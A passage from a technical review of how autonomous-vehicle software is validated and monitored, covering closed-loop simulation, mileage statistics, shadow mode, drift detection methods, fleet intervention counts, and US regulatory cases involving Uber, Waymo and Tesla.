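Open-loop results are a better guide when developers compare versions of one design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained models of the same type with increasing amounts of computing power. Both the loss on recorded data and the number of failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations fell. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* reports a similar pattern for one model trained on increasing amounts of data. However, the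 Waymo study counted a drive as a failure if the car crashed or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. Because the closed-loop measure also depended partly on similarity to human driving, it was more likely to agree with the open-loop loss.

### Waymo's case for closed-loop simulation

Waymo argues that replaying recordings is not enough because the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". Suppose a car cuts across three lanes and Waymo's software brakes hard. In a replay, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and may drive through the braking vehicle. In a closed-loop simulation, the car behind can brake or change lanes, so engineers can check whether the hard braking caused a new danger. They can also create situations too rare or too dangerous to stage on a road.

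This is a strong argument for closed-loop tests over replays, but it does not show how well the simulator matches the road. Simulated drivers may brake more readily than real ones, and artificial rain may affect a network differently from real rain. In earlier work with a small car, Stocco and colleagues found that about 60% of results transferred between virtual and physical tests. Their system was much simpler than Waymo's, and Waymo reports no such figure. Guan and colleagues recommend using at least one test on real recordings and one reactive simulation, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

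Waymo also maintains that nothing can replace driving without a person in the car. A human supervisor may take over before a mistake has consequences, and a simulator may leave out the situation that causes it. However, developers can collect driverless miles only after someone has judged the software safe enough to drive alone, so the first release has to be supported by other evidence.

### How far a car must drive without a failure

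Road tests avoid doubts about the simulator, but the worst failures are rare. Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal accident in every mile, independently of the other miles. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

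Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation in 2016 to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, it would have to drive

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test. The expected number of deaths over 275 million miles would be 1.5, and the chance of having none would be only 22%. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Stricter goals lengthen the test further. Esen and Liao cite an estimate of 6.62 billion kilometres for highly automated driving, about 15 times RAND's 275 million miles.

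Developers can get results sooner by counting minor crashes, which happen far more often than serious ones. But a car that has few minor crashes could still fail to recognise a person lying on the road. The bound on the crash rate also applies only to the mix of roads and weather in the test, so a crash-free record on dry motorways is little evidence of how safely the car would drive on a city street at night.

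### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly, the mileage count starts again when developers change the software. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives four million miles a week and receives a new version every six weeks. Each version then drives 24 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, the upper bound would be 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the US rate. Combining the miles of several versions lowers the bound only if the versions are equally safe, which is what the developers want to show.

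*Transfer Assurance* explains that even a small update causes this problem because developers may be unable to predict how a small change in the training data affects a network. Current practice would therefore require a full assessment and a new safety case, but the paper argues that the effort should be proportional to the change. A safety argument may also no longer hold when the surroundings change. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) gives the example of a factory vehicle used on another shop floor with narrower corridors.

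Developers can reduce the work by testing only the situations in which the old and new versions behave differently. Suppose the versions differ in one mile out of 1,000, and the developers want these miles to add at most one death per 100 million miles overall. The risk of a fatal accident in a mile where they differ must then be below one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 300,000 such miles without a death. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter that many, so waiting for them on the road saves no driving. Developers can avoid that driving by recreating the differing situations in a simulator, but the result again depends on how realistic the simulator is.

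The comparison also has to cover whole drives, because a new version that steers half a degree further to the right may count as unchanged in every frame and still leave the lane.

### Shadow mode

Developers can search for such differences on live data. In shadow mode, the new version runs in a car that the current version or a person is driving. It receives the camera images and other sensor data it would use to drive, and outputs its own detected objects, path or braking decision, but the car does not act on them. Guissouma, Zink and Sax (2023) use this arrangement to assess updated models in *Continuous Safety Assessment of Updated Supervised Learning Models in Shadow Mode*.

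A fleet records too much data to upload all of it, so software in the car selects what to keep. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first proposing this for mass-produced cars and lists typical triggers:

- Two cameras give conflicting results for the same object.
- An object flickers or vanishes between frames.
- The software plans to accelerate while another vehicle cuts in.
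- It detects an obstacle ahead but does not try to avoid it.

Someone must then decide which output was right. The driver's own action is the easiest label to obtain, but drivers make mistakes, and often more than one action is safe. Human reviewers also disagree with one another. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, where engineers trained a network to trigger emergency braking. Reviewers with different tolerances for risk labelled examples inconsistently close to the moment when braking becomes necessary. The engineers therefore trained a preliminary model and stopped using labels near that moment that conflicted with its output. Another network labelled most of the remaining data, and a check based on the vehicles' motion filtered out implausible labels.

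Emergency braking suits shadow mode because it is a single decision that software can log without carrying out. If a network would have braked and the driver continued without incident, it was probably a false alarm. If the driver narrowly avoided a crash and the network did not react, it probably missed a hazard. If the network raised no false alarms over a million kilometres, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about three per million kilometres, by the 3/n rule.

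Yet engineers cannot learn from shadow mode whether braking would have prevented a crash, or whether the car behind would have stopped in time. The limits are greater for software that steers continuously. If the new version has the half-degree error from the earlier example, shadow mode records an error of half a degree in every frame, because the driver or the old version keeps the car in its lane. If the new version would have slowed down earlier, the emergency in the log might never have occurred. Shadow mode is therefore an open-loop test, although its data are recent and contain situations at the rate they occur on the road. Agreement between versions is also weak evidence, since both can miss the same pedestrian.

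A company has to let the new version act to observe the consequences. Li Auto tested candidates in closed-loop simulation and then released them in stages. Over six months and a billion kilometres, the network made more than 100 correct activations for each false one. The distance driven without an accident was 35% longer than with the earlier system, which used only written rules. The accident figure is more informative about safety, because the activation ratio leaves out hazards for which the car never braked. However, the accident figure was collected after release, when customers were already relying on the system.

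### Which tests the architecture allows

Most of these tests work with any architecture, because they need only a path, a command or a record of how the car drove.

| Test | What the driving system must provide | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Component results by condition | Readable intermediate results | Whether an error affects the path |
| Path error on recordings | A path | Whether the car recovers from its own errors |
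| Recordings scored for safety | A path | How other road users would react |
| Closed-loop simulation | A path or command | Whether the simulator matches the road |
| Distance without failures | Normal driving | How other versions or conditions compare |
| Shadow mode | A path, command or intermediate results | What the software's own actions would cause |

In shadow mode, engineers can compare two end-to-end models by the paths they plan. If one model misses a pedestrian but both plan safe paths, engineers need object lists to detect the error. Li Auto's network takes the positions and speeds of tracked road users as input, so its tests also depend on a perception system that provides this data.

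The architecture also affects how much work simulation takes. A planner that reads objects can be tested with simulated objects, which are easy to generate, but these tests leave out perception errors. An end-to-end model needs realistic images from every camera, and errors in those images can affect the result.

Guan and colleagues ask researchers to state which intermediate outputs they use only in training and which remain in the finished system. If developers remove an object detector before release, they can still use its earlier results to study what the network learned, but they would have to put it back before using it to compare versions in shadow mode.

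## How drift is detected while vehicles are in service

Engineers can compare a network's outputs with labels before release, but the correct answer is usually unknown on the road. If a fleet's cameras report 100,000 pedestrians one month and 90,000 the next, there may have been fewer pedestrians, or the network may have missed more of them. Engineers therefore have to infer a fall in accuracy from other evidence.

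Developers often use drift in the inputs or predictions as a stand-in for accuracy, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 sources. Engineers can also estimate accuracy from the network's behaviour, or count events that tend to follow errors, such as hard braking or a driver taking over.

### Comparing field data with training data

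A basic drift test compares one measured quantity, such as image brightness, in two sets of images. Let F_train(x) be the share of training images with a brightness of x or less, and F_field(x) the same share for recent images from the road. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_train(x) − F_field(x)| over all x

Suppose the software sorts images into five levels of brightness, and autumn brings more driving in the dark.

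| Brightness level | Training images at or below it | Field images at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (darkest) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Here D is 0.25. With 1,000 independent images in each set, chance would produce a gap above about 0.06 less than 5% of the time, so the change is almost certainly real. With a million images in each set, that threshold falls to about 0.002, so a test on data from a large fleet will detect differences far too small to matter. Consecutive frames look alike, so a test that treats them as independent will raise too many alarms.

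SafeML, a method from 2020, uses such distances to decide whether to trust a classifier. During training, it stores the distribution of each input feature for each class. In service, it collects a buffer of inputs, groups them by the label the classifier gives them and measures how far each group has moved from the training data. The car keeps driving if the distance is small, but the system can ask the driver to take over if it is large. In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues tested the idea on artificial patterns of points and simulated network traffic, and found that the distances were related to accuracy. But the results depended on which distance measure was used, and for one classifier, two of the measures led to a large overestimate of its accuracy.

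Grouping images by the classifier's own labels can hide drift when those labels are wrong. If a network labels wheelchair users as cyclists, their images are added to a much larger group of images of real cyclists and may barely change that group's distribution.

In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tried the distances on driving images. They trained a network to classify labelled objects cut out of the nuImages dataset, which has 23 classes of road users and obstacles. The network's accuracy on the test images averaged 91%, ranging from 98% for the best class to 76% for barriers. For each class, they also calculated five distances between training and test images. They report a correlation between distance and accuracy. Barriers stood out on both, probably because the class contains many different kinds of barrier.

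This is weak evidence that the method can detect drift. Bergler and colleagues split the data at random, so the test images came from the same drives as the rest, with no change over time. A class can also have a large distance just because its members vary a lot. They give no correlation coefficient, and in their discussion they also describe larger distances where accuracy was better, whereas a monitor needs distances that grow as accuracy falls. They did not set an alarm threshold, and the calculation was too slow to run in a moving car.

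Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (*Keep your Distance*, 2022) addressed the missing threshold and the buffer size, using a classifier that labelled simulated driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. A statistical calculation gave a minimum of 91 samples, which they raised to 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the training data was 0.083 for misclassified samples and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. For moderate driving, they found thresholds that separated good batches from bad ones fairly well. For dangerous driving, where a monitor matters most, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse.

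The test was also easier than real use. Farhad and colleagues counted a batch as bad only if every sample in it was wrong, and as good if at least 80% were right, so they did not test batches that were half wrong. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, the distances separated right from wrong answers completely, but most of the wrong answers came from a type of sign that the researchers had left out of training. They calculated those distances from the network's last layer instead of from pixels, and a carmaker that buys a sealed camera unit could not access that layer.

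### Adding up small deviations

Drift can build up so slowly that no single day or week looks unusual. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they are too large to be chance:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k)

Here x_t is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero and cannot fall below it. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

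Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 km a week and drivers normally intervene 10 times a week. Engineers want to detect a rise to 15. They set k to 2.5, half the difference, and h to 10. In week 4 the true rate rises to 15.

| Week | Interventions | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 13 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 12.5 |

The alarm comes in week 8, the fifth week of the higher rate. Even the 17 interventions in week 6 would not have been remarkable by themselves, because a normal week has 17 or more about 3% of the time. With a lower threshold, the alarm would come sooner, but there would also be more false alarms.

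The same test can run inside a car. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies it to a network that forecasts where road users will go. Labels are usually lacking in service, but the car can check these forecasts a few seconds later by observing where everyone went. At each step, the test divides the likelihood of the latest error after a change by its likelihood before the change, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. In one run, the change came at step 490 and the alarm followed at step 504. Over 10,000 trials for each version of the test, the delay was between 3 and 8 samples, depending on how the version modelled the errors. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sorts forecasting errors into several typical patterns, or modes,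 and sets a separate threshold for each. It detects changes sooner than a single threshold does, with no more false alarms.

Both methods need a driving system that outputs forecasts for individual road users. They also depend on perception, since the car makes no forecast for a pedestrian it never detected, so there is no forecast error to measure.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers can create a substitute for missing labels by damaging images on purpose. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe how to train a monitor this way:

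1. List the factors that could harm the network, such as fog or grease on the lens, and write functions that imitate them.
2. Apply these functions to a clean, labelled dataset at several strengths and in every combination.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on each damaged set.
4. Label each set by the level of risk that this accuracy implies.
5. Divide the labelled images into training and test data.
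6. Train a second network to recognise the risk level from the image alone.
7. Test this monitor on the remaining images.

One test of the monitor used a network that reads speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. Combining five strengths of haze with five of blur gave 25 sets of 4,110 images each. The car would drive normally if the network's accuracy was above 70%, limit its speed between 40% and 70%, and stop or hand over to a person below 40%. Accuracy was in the normal range on 15 sets, in the middle range on seven, and below 40% on three. The monitor assigned 92% of images to the right level, whereas always answering "normal" would have been right for 60%.

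In service, the monitor needs only the camera image, and engineers could track drift by counting how often each risk level occurs. But Vardal and colleagues tested it with the same haze and blur functions they had used in training, so it is unknown whether it would recognise real spray, snow or a scratched lens. Because it estimates average accuracy under given conditions, it would also give no warning about a new type of sign in clear weather.

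*LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) uses both the image and the lane detector's output to estimate how well the detector works in places where nobody has labelled the lanes. It estimates the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. A small network computes this estimate from a general-purpose image network's description of the scene and the detector's internal features for each lane. The estimator learns from labelled data that resemble the detector's training data. The researchers then tested it on other road types, weather and times of day, using clips of about 200 frames.

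| Measure | LanePerf | Detector's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the estimated F1 score | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| Rank correlation with the true score | 0.727 | 0.669 |
| Average error on highways | 0.103 | 0.074 |
| Average error in parking lots | 0.188 | 0.195 |

With an average error of 0.117, the estimator can reveal large drops in the detector's score but not modest ones. The true score fell from 0.60 in residential areas to 0.41 in other urban areas. It fell only from 0.61 in clear weather to 0.54 in overcast weather, a drop smaller than the typical error for a single clip. Averaging over many clips would help if the errors went in both directions, but not if the estimator consistently overestimated the score in overcast weather.

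LanePerf can also produce an estimate when the detector finds no lanes. With no confidence values to average, the average-confidence method gives a score of zero, even if the image contains no lanes. When Wu and colleagues removed the lane features and used only the image, LanePerf did worse than average confidence. The best version therefore needs access to the detector's internal features, which a supplier may not provide.

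Engineers can also compare two detectors by how stable their outputs are. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) makes harmless changes to an image and measures how well a detector's boxes still overlap. This needs no labels, but a detector's outputs can also be stable when it misses the same pedestrian every time.

### A few labels among many images

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should ignore changes that leave performance intact, and that engineers should be able to check continuously without causing more false alarms. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every week, would produce two or three false alarms a year. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) pursues the same aim by tracking estimated errors instead of changes in the inputs. Where labels are generated automatically,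 a small number of human labels can correct many of them.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, point out that methods with no labels at all need assumptions about the model that are hard to check. They therefore combine N images that only a machine has labelled with n images that people have labelled as well. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

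R = (1/N) Σ m_j + (1/n) Σ (h_i − m_i)

where m is 1 if the monitored network is wrong according to the machine label and 0 otherwise, and h is the same according to the human label. Suppose the network is wrong on 2% of 100,000 images by the machine labels. On 1,000 further images, it is wrong on 2.1% by the machine labels and 3.6% by the human ones. The machine labels understate the error by 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.5%.

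The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however accurate the machine labels are. It requires people to label a random sample of what the fleet encounters, but carmakers often upload only the scenes that a trigger selected. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested it on image classification, language models and telecommunications, but not on driving.

Their alarm also uses the average error since monitoring began, which reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the error rate is 2% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 5%, and engineers tolerate an average of 3%. Even with perfect measurements, the average takes 25 weeks after the jump to reach that limit. Restarting the average with each software version would shorten the delay.

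### Monitoring over several time scales

Some errors can be detected immediately, while others become apparent only over time. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) propose combining monitors that operate over different timescales. They argue that a well-designed system can tolerate one wrong output, but that persistent errors are more likely to coincide with another failure.

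- Present-time monitoring checks whether the current input or output is within its limits. In a car, it might flag an image that is too dark.
- Near-past monitoring looks for patterns over a short window, such as a pedestrian who repeatedly appears and vanishes.
- Near-future monitoring extends a trend. If the lane position is moving steadily towards a limit, it can warn before the car gets there.

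A separate offline function collects operational data, checks it for drift and adjusts the settings of the onboard monitors. Dividing the work this way suits a fleet because a car can react to a dark image within a fraction of a second, but a gradual loss of accuracy at dusk may become visible only after thousands of trips.

Kaakai and Raffi tested only the present-time part, in a Renault factory where a network classifies photographs of welds. The monitor checks each photograph for blur and unsuitable brightness. On 11,000 images, the monitor found 90% to 100% of the seriously degraded ones, but between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. These figures measure how well it recognises bad photographs, which is easier than recognising wrong decisions about welds. They do not yet show that combining time scales detects more failures.

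### Counting interventions across a fleet

Interventions, hard braking and rejections by a checker are closer to safety than image statistics, and a company can count them with any architecture. The difficulty is that they are rare. Let λ₀ be the normal rate and λ₁ the rate that engineers want to detect. The distance they need is approximately

n = ((1.645 √λ₀ + 0.84 √λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀))²

The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With a baseline of 10 interventions per 100,000 km and a rise of 50%, to 15, the result is

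n = ((1.645 × 3.16 + 0.84 × 3.87) / 5)² ≈ 2.9

in units of 100,000 km, or about 290,000 km. Engineers would expect 29 interventions over that distance at the old rate and about 43 at the new one, and would raise an alarm at roughly 38.

One car driving 15,000 km a year would take about 19 years to cover the distance, while a fleet of 1,000 such cars would take about a week. Detecting this kind of drift is therefore a task for the manufacturer, which has data from the whole fleet, rather than for software in a single car.

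The calculation assumes that engineers know the baseline exactly. If they have to estimate it from an equally long period before a software update, they need about 620,000 km in each period. The calculation also assumes that interventions are independent, but one badly marked roadworks site can cause dozens in a day. Drivers may also come to trust the system and take over less often, so the intervention rate can fall even if the software stays the same or gets worse.

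A change in interventions on one type of road can be hard to see in the overall rate. Suppose roads with temporary markings make up 10% of the distance and have the same baseline rate as the rest. If interventions there rise by 50%, the overall rate rises only from 10 to 10.5 per 100,000 km. Detecting that increase takes about 25 million km, or 20 months for the 1,000 cars. If engineers count interventions on those roads separately, they again need only 290,000 km on them, which the fleet covers in ten weeks.

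Splitting the data into groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Keeping the overall chance at 5% requires a stricter threshold, which roughly doubles the driving distance needed to detect drift in each group. Engineers therefore have to choose groups that are likely to reveal a problem, such as data from the conditions in which the network did worst before release.

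### When drift does no harm

An event rate can also rise although the software drives as well as before. Suppose drivers intervene 5 times per 100,000 km on motorways and 30 times in cities. With 80% of the distance on motorways, the overall rate is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10

If customers start to use the system more in cities and the motorway share drops to 70%, the overall rate rises by 25% to 12.5, even though the rate on each type of road has not changed. Retraining the network because of this alarm would be a mistake, though the company may still want to know that customers now use the system more often where it has more trouble.

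Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, measured such changes in road tests by the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. They kept the driving software the same. A network compressed each recorded scene into 64 numbers, and a classifier then predicted which of two sets the scene came from. If the sets are alike, the classifier is right half the time. It was right 53.3% of the time for different weeks in one region and 66.5% of the time for different regions in the same week. These results imply that the share of driving made up by some group of scenes differed by at least about 7 percentage points between weeks and 33 between regions. A company that expands to a new city can therefore expect a much larger shift than from one week to the next.

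Lu and colleagues also used the method to identify what had changed between weeks: there were more U-turns because of changed test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down. They then reweighted the scenes from one week to match the mix in two later weeks and predicted how often the later drives would be uncomfortable, with errors of 0.96% and 0.50% relative to the true rates. Engineers could use the same calculation to tell whether an alarm comes from a change in the scenes or a change in the driving. If the discomfort rate is higher than the new mix of scenes explains, the driving may have become worse.

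The study did not test that use, because the software never changed. The method also assumes that similar scenes carry the same risk in both periods. It describes a scene using the road layout, the car's own motion, and the positions and speeds of tracked road users, so the description would omit fog and any pedestrian the perception system missed.

An input test alone cannot separate harmful drift from harmless drift, as these examples show.

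| Change | Input statistics | Network's accuracy in a given situation |
|---|---|---|
| A city repaints its buses, and the network still detects them | Change | Stays the same |
| Customers drive more in cities | Change | Stays the same |
| A lens becomes cloudy | Change | Falls |
| A familiar sign takes on a new meaning | Stay the same | Falls |

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) evaluates a drift detector for motion forecasts mainly by whether it can distinguish familiar scenes from scenes in new cities or in rain, sleet or snow, rather than by whether it can detect that the forecasts have become worse.

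### What a car must record

After a real alarm, engineers have to find the cause. *TRACE* (2026) points out that established drift tests track the error rate of one model. In a layered system, perception, decision-making and command execution can each drift. These tests cannot show which one did, so the architecture has to provide that information.

| Record | What engineers can find out |
|---|---|
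| Versions of the driving network, checker and map | Whether the change began with an update |
| Sensor data from before and after the event | Whether the same software fails again in a replay |
| Intermediate results | Whether perception, prediction or planning went wrong |
| Rejected paths and the rule each one broke | Whether the driver became worse or the checker stricter |
| Distance by road type, light and weather | Whether the rate rose or the car was used differently |

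Suppose the checker rejects twice as many paths at dusk as it did a month ago. If the increase began with a new version of the checker, engineers should examine its rules first. If versions and distances are unchanged, the object lists may show that the camera now detects pedestrians later than the lidar does. Engineers would then inspect the lenses and the perception network.

Version records matter because an intended update can look like drift. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes an update to the servers behind a parking service. Three drift detectors all reacted to the new pattern of processor use, and the system raised an alarm after about ten minutes. Software that learns on the road would make versions harder to track. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*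 (2026) proposes models that keep adjusting their weights while driving, and acknowledges that errors can accumulate over successive adjustments. Two cars with the same release would soon have different weights, so each car would have to save its weights or a record of every adjustment.

If an end-to-end model drives without readable outputs, the log contains no intermediate results. Developers who removed these outputs after training can reattach them and rerun the model on the recorded images, but only if the car saved the exact inputs, the model version and the network's internal state from earlier frames. If the model never had such outputs, engineers can run a separate detector on the images to find what was visible, but this doesn't show what the driving model recognised.

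Bandwidth limits how much of this a car can send. In *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), an engineer says that even a one-gigabit connection could not carry the data from a test fleet. Suppose each car records one gigabyte a minute and drives for an hour a day. A fleet of 1,000 cars would produce 60 terabytes daily. At the baseline rate above, the fleet would have about four interventions a day, and uploading 30 seconds around each would take two gigabytes. But these clips would leave out every error that did not lead to an intervention. A small random sample of ordinary driving would include some of these errors, and would also supply the images that people need to label for an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

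Privacy rules restrict the same recordings because they show faces and number plates. A company can send object lists and counts instead of video, but these leave out any pedestrian the detector missed, so reviewers cannot use them to find the error. Blurring faces before upload keeps most of the scene but changes the image, so a pedestrian detector may produce a different result in the replay than on the road.

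## How new failure modes come to light in service, and what regulators require

A failure mode that developers missed before release may first appear as a statistical alarm, a crash, a traffic citation or a video on local television. US federal records describe three cases in enough detail to follow them from the first signal to the attempted correction. They involve a prototype with a test driver, a driverless robotaxi, and a driver-assistance system that customers supervise. The vehicles had different tasks and drove very different distances, so the cases cannot show which architecture is safest.

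### A test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not write rules, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's log and described the last seconds before impact in its final report of November 2019.

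| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 s | Predicted a collision but held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The car was travelling at about 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), so the pedestrian was roughly 110 metres away when the software first detected her. That was early enough, because with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road, the car needed about 37 metres to stop. But the software discarded an object's movement history whenever it changed the object's label, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's lane. Uber's developers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay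 to prevent needless braking after false alarms.

The Volvo had its own checker, a factory system for collision warning and emergency braking, but that system was disabled whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

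One warning sign before the crash was that the system repeatedly changed its label for the pedestrian. She was still about 52 metres away 2.7 seconds before impact, so a monitor that reacted to such changes could have stopped the car in time, though it might also have braked for many harmless objects. Another warning sign was that the test driver was watching a television programme on a phone. Uber recorded its test drivers on video but rarely reviewed the recordings.

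Nobody acted on either signal until a person had died. Uber stopped testing on public roads and resumed about nine months later. By then it had changed the software to keep movement histories, removed the delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The log recorded labels, predicted paths and braking decisions separately, so the NTSB could establish that detection had worked and the later steps had not.

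### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the signals were still active. Waymo gave this explanation in a filing to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

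| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the new software widely |
| 22 September | First known case, identified by Waymo's field monitoring |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | All affected vehicles receive the fix |
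| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo updated the last vehicle 56 days after the first known case. At NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour, so a monitor that counted only crashes would not have detected it.

People outside the company noticed the problem at about the same time. In September, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving round a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The Austin school district wrote a letter that NHTSA published. NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that the federal investigation began with a media report. Given how far the fleet had driven, NHTSA thought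 it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The fix removed one cause, but cars continued to pass buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading pupils. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not determine a probable cause. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The Waymo car behaved as in the earlier cases, but this time a person had given it wrong information, which no change to the prediction software would have prevented.

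On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents that prompted it happened after Waymo had finished updating the fleet (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, while Waymo said it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Citations depend on someone recording and reporting the car, so their absence is encouraging but does not prove that the behaviour has stopped. The inquiry was still open in early December.

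Waymo's engineers could trace the autumn failures to a change in prediction and its effect on one feature. That precision is an advantage of having separate predictions to examine, although the explanation came from Waymo and NHTSA did not derive it independently. The recall report does not mention the validation layer that Waymo says checks every path against traffic laws, so it is unknown whether that layer was already running in autumn 2025 and, if so, why it accepted these paths.

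### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system and relying on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that is meant to recognise when conditions such as low sun or dust impair the cameras and then warn the driver.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after receiving reports of four crashes in such conditions, including one that killed a pedestrian. Companies must file these reports, as explained below, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives them as the reason for the investigation. The agency had identified nine crashes by March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until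 just before impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and its monitor thus failed in the same conditions, and the car had no radar to detect what the cameras missed.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, in June 2024. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, so this gap does not prove that the report was late. The day after reporting the crash, Tesla began developing an update to the monitor. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed.

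Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Engineers can count a type of crash only if their software or staff label it consistently.

NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. It now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Among other things, it asked for:

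- the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the monitor, and the threshold at which each raises an alarm
- the size of the training and test datasets, and how many examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust
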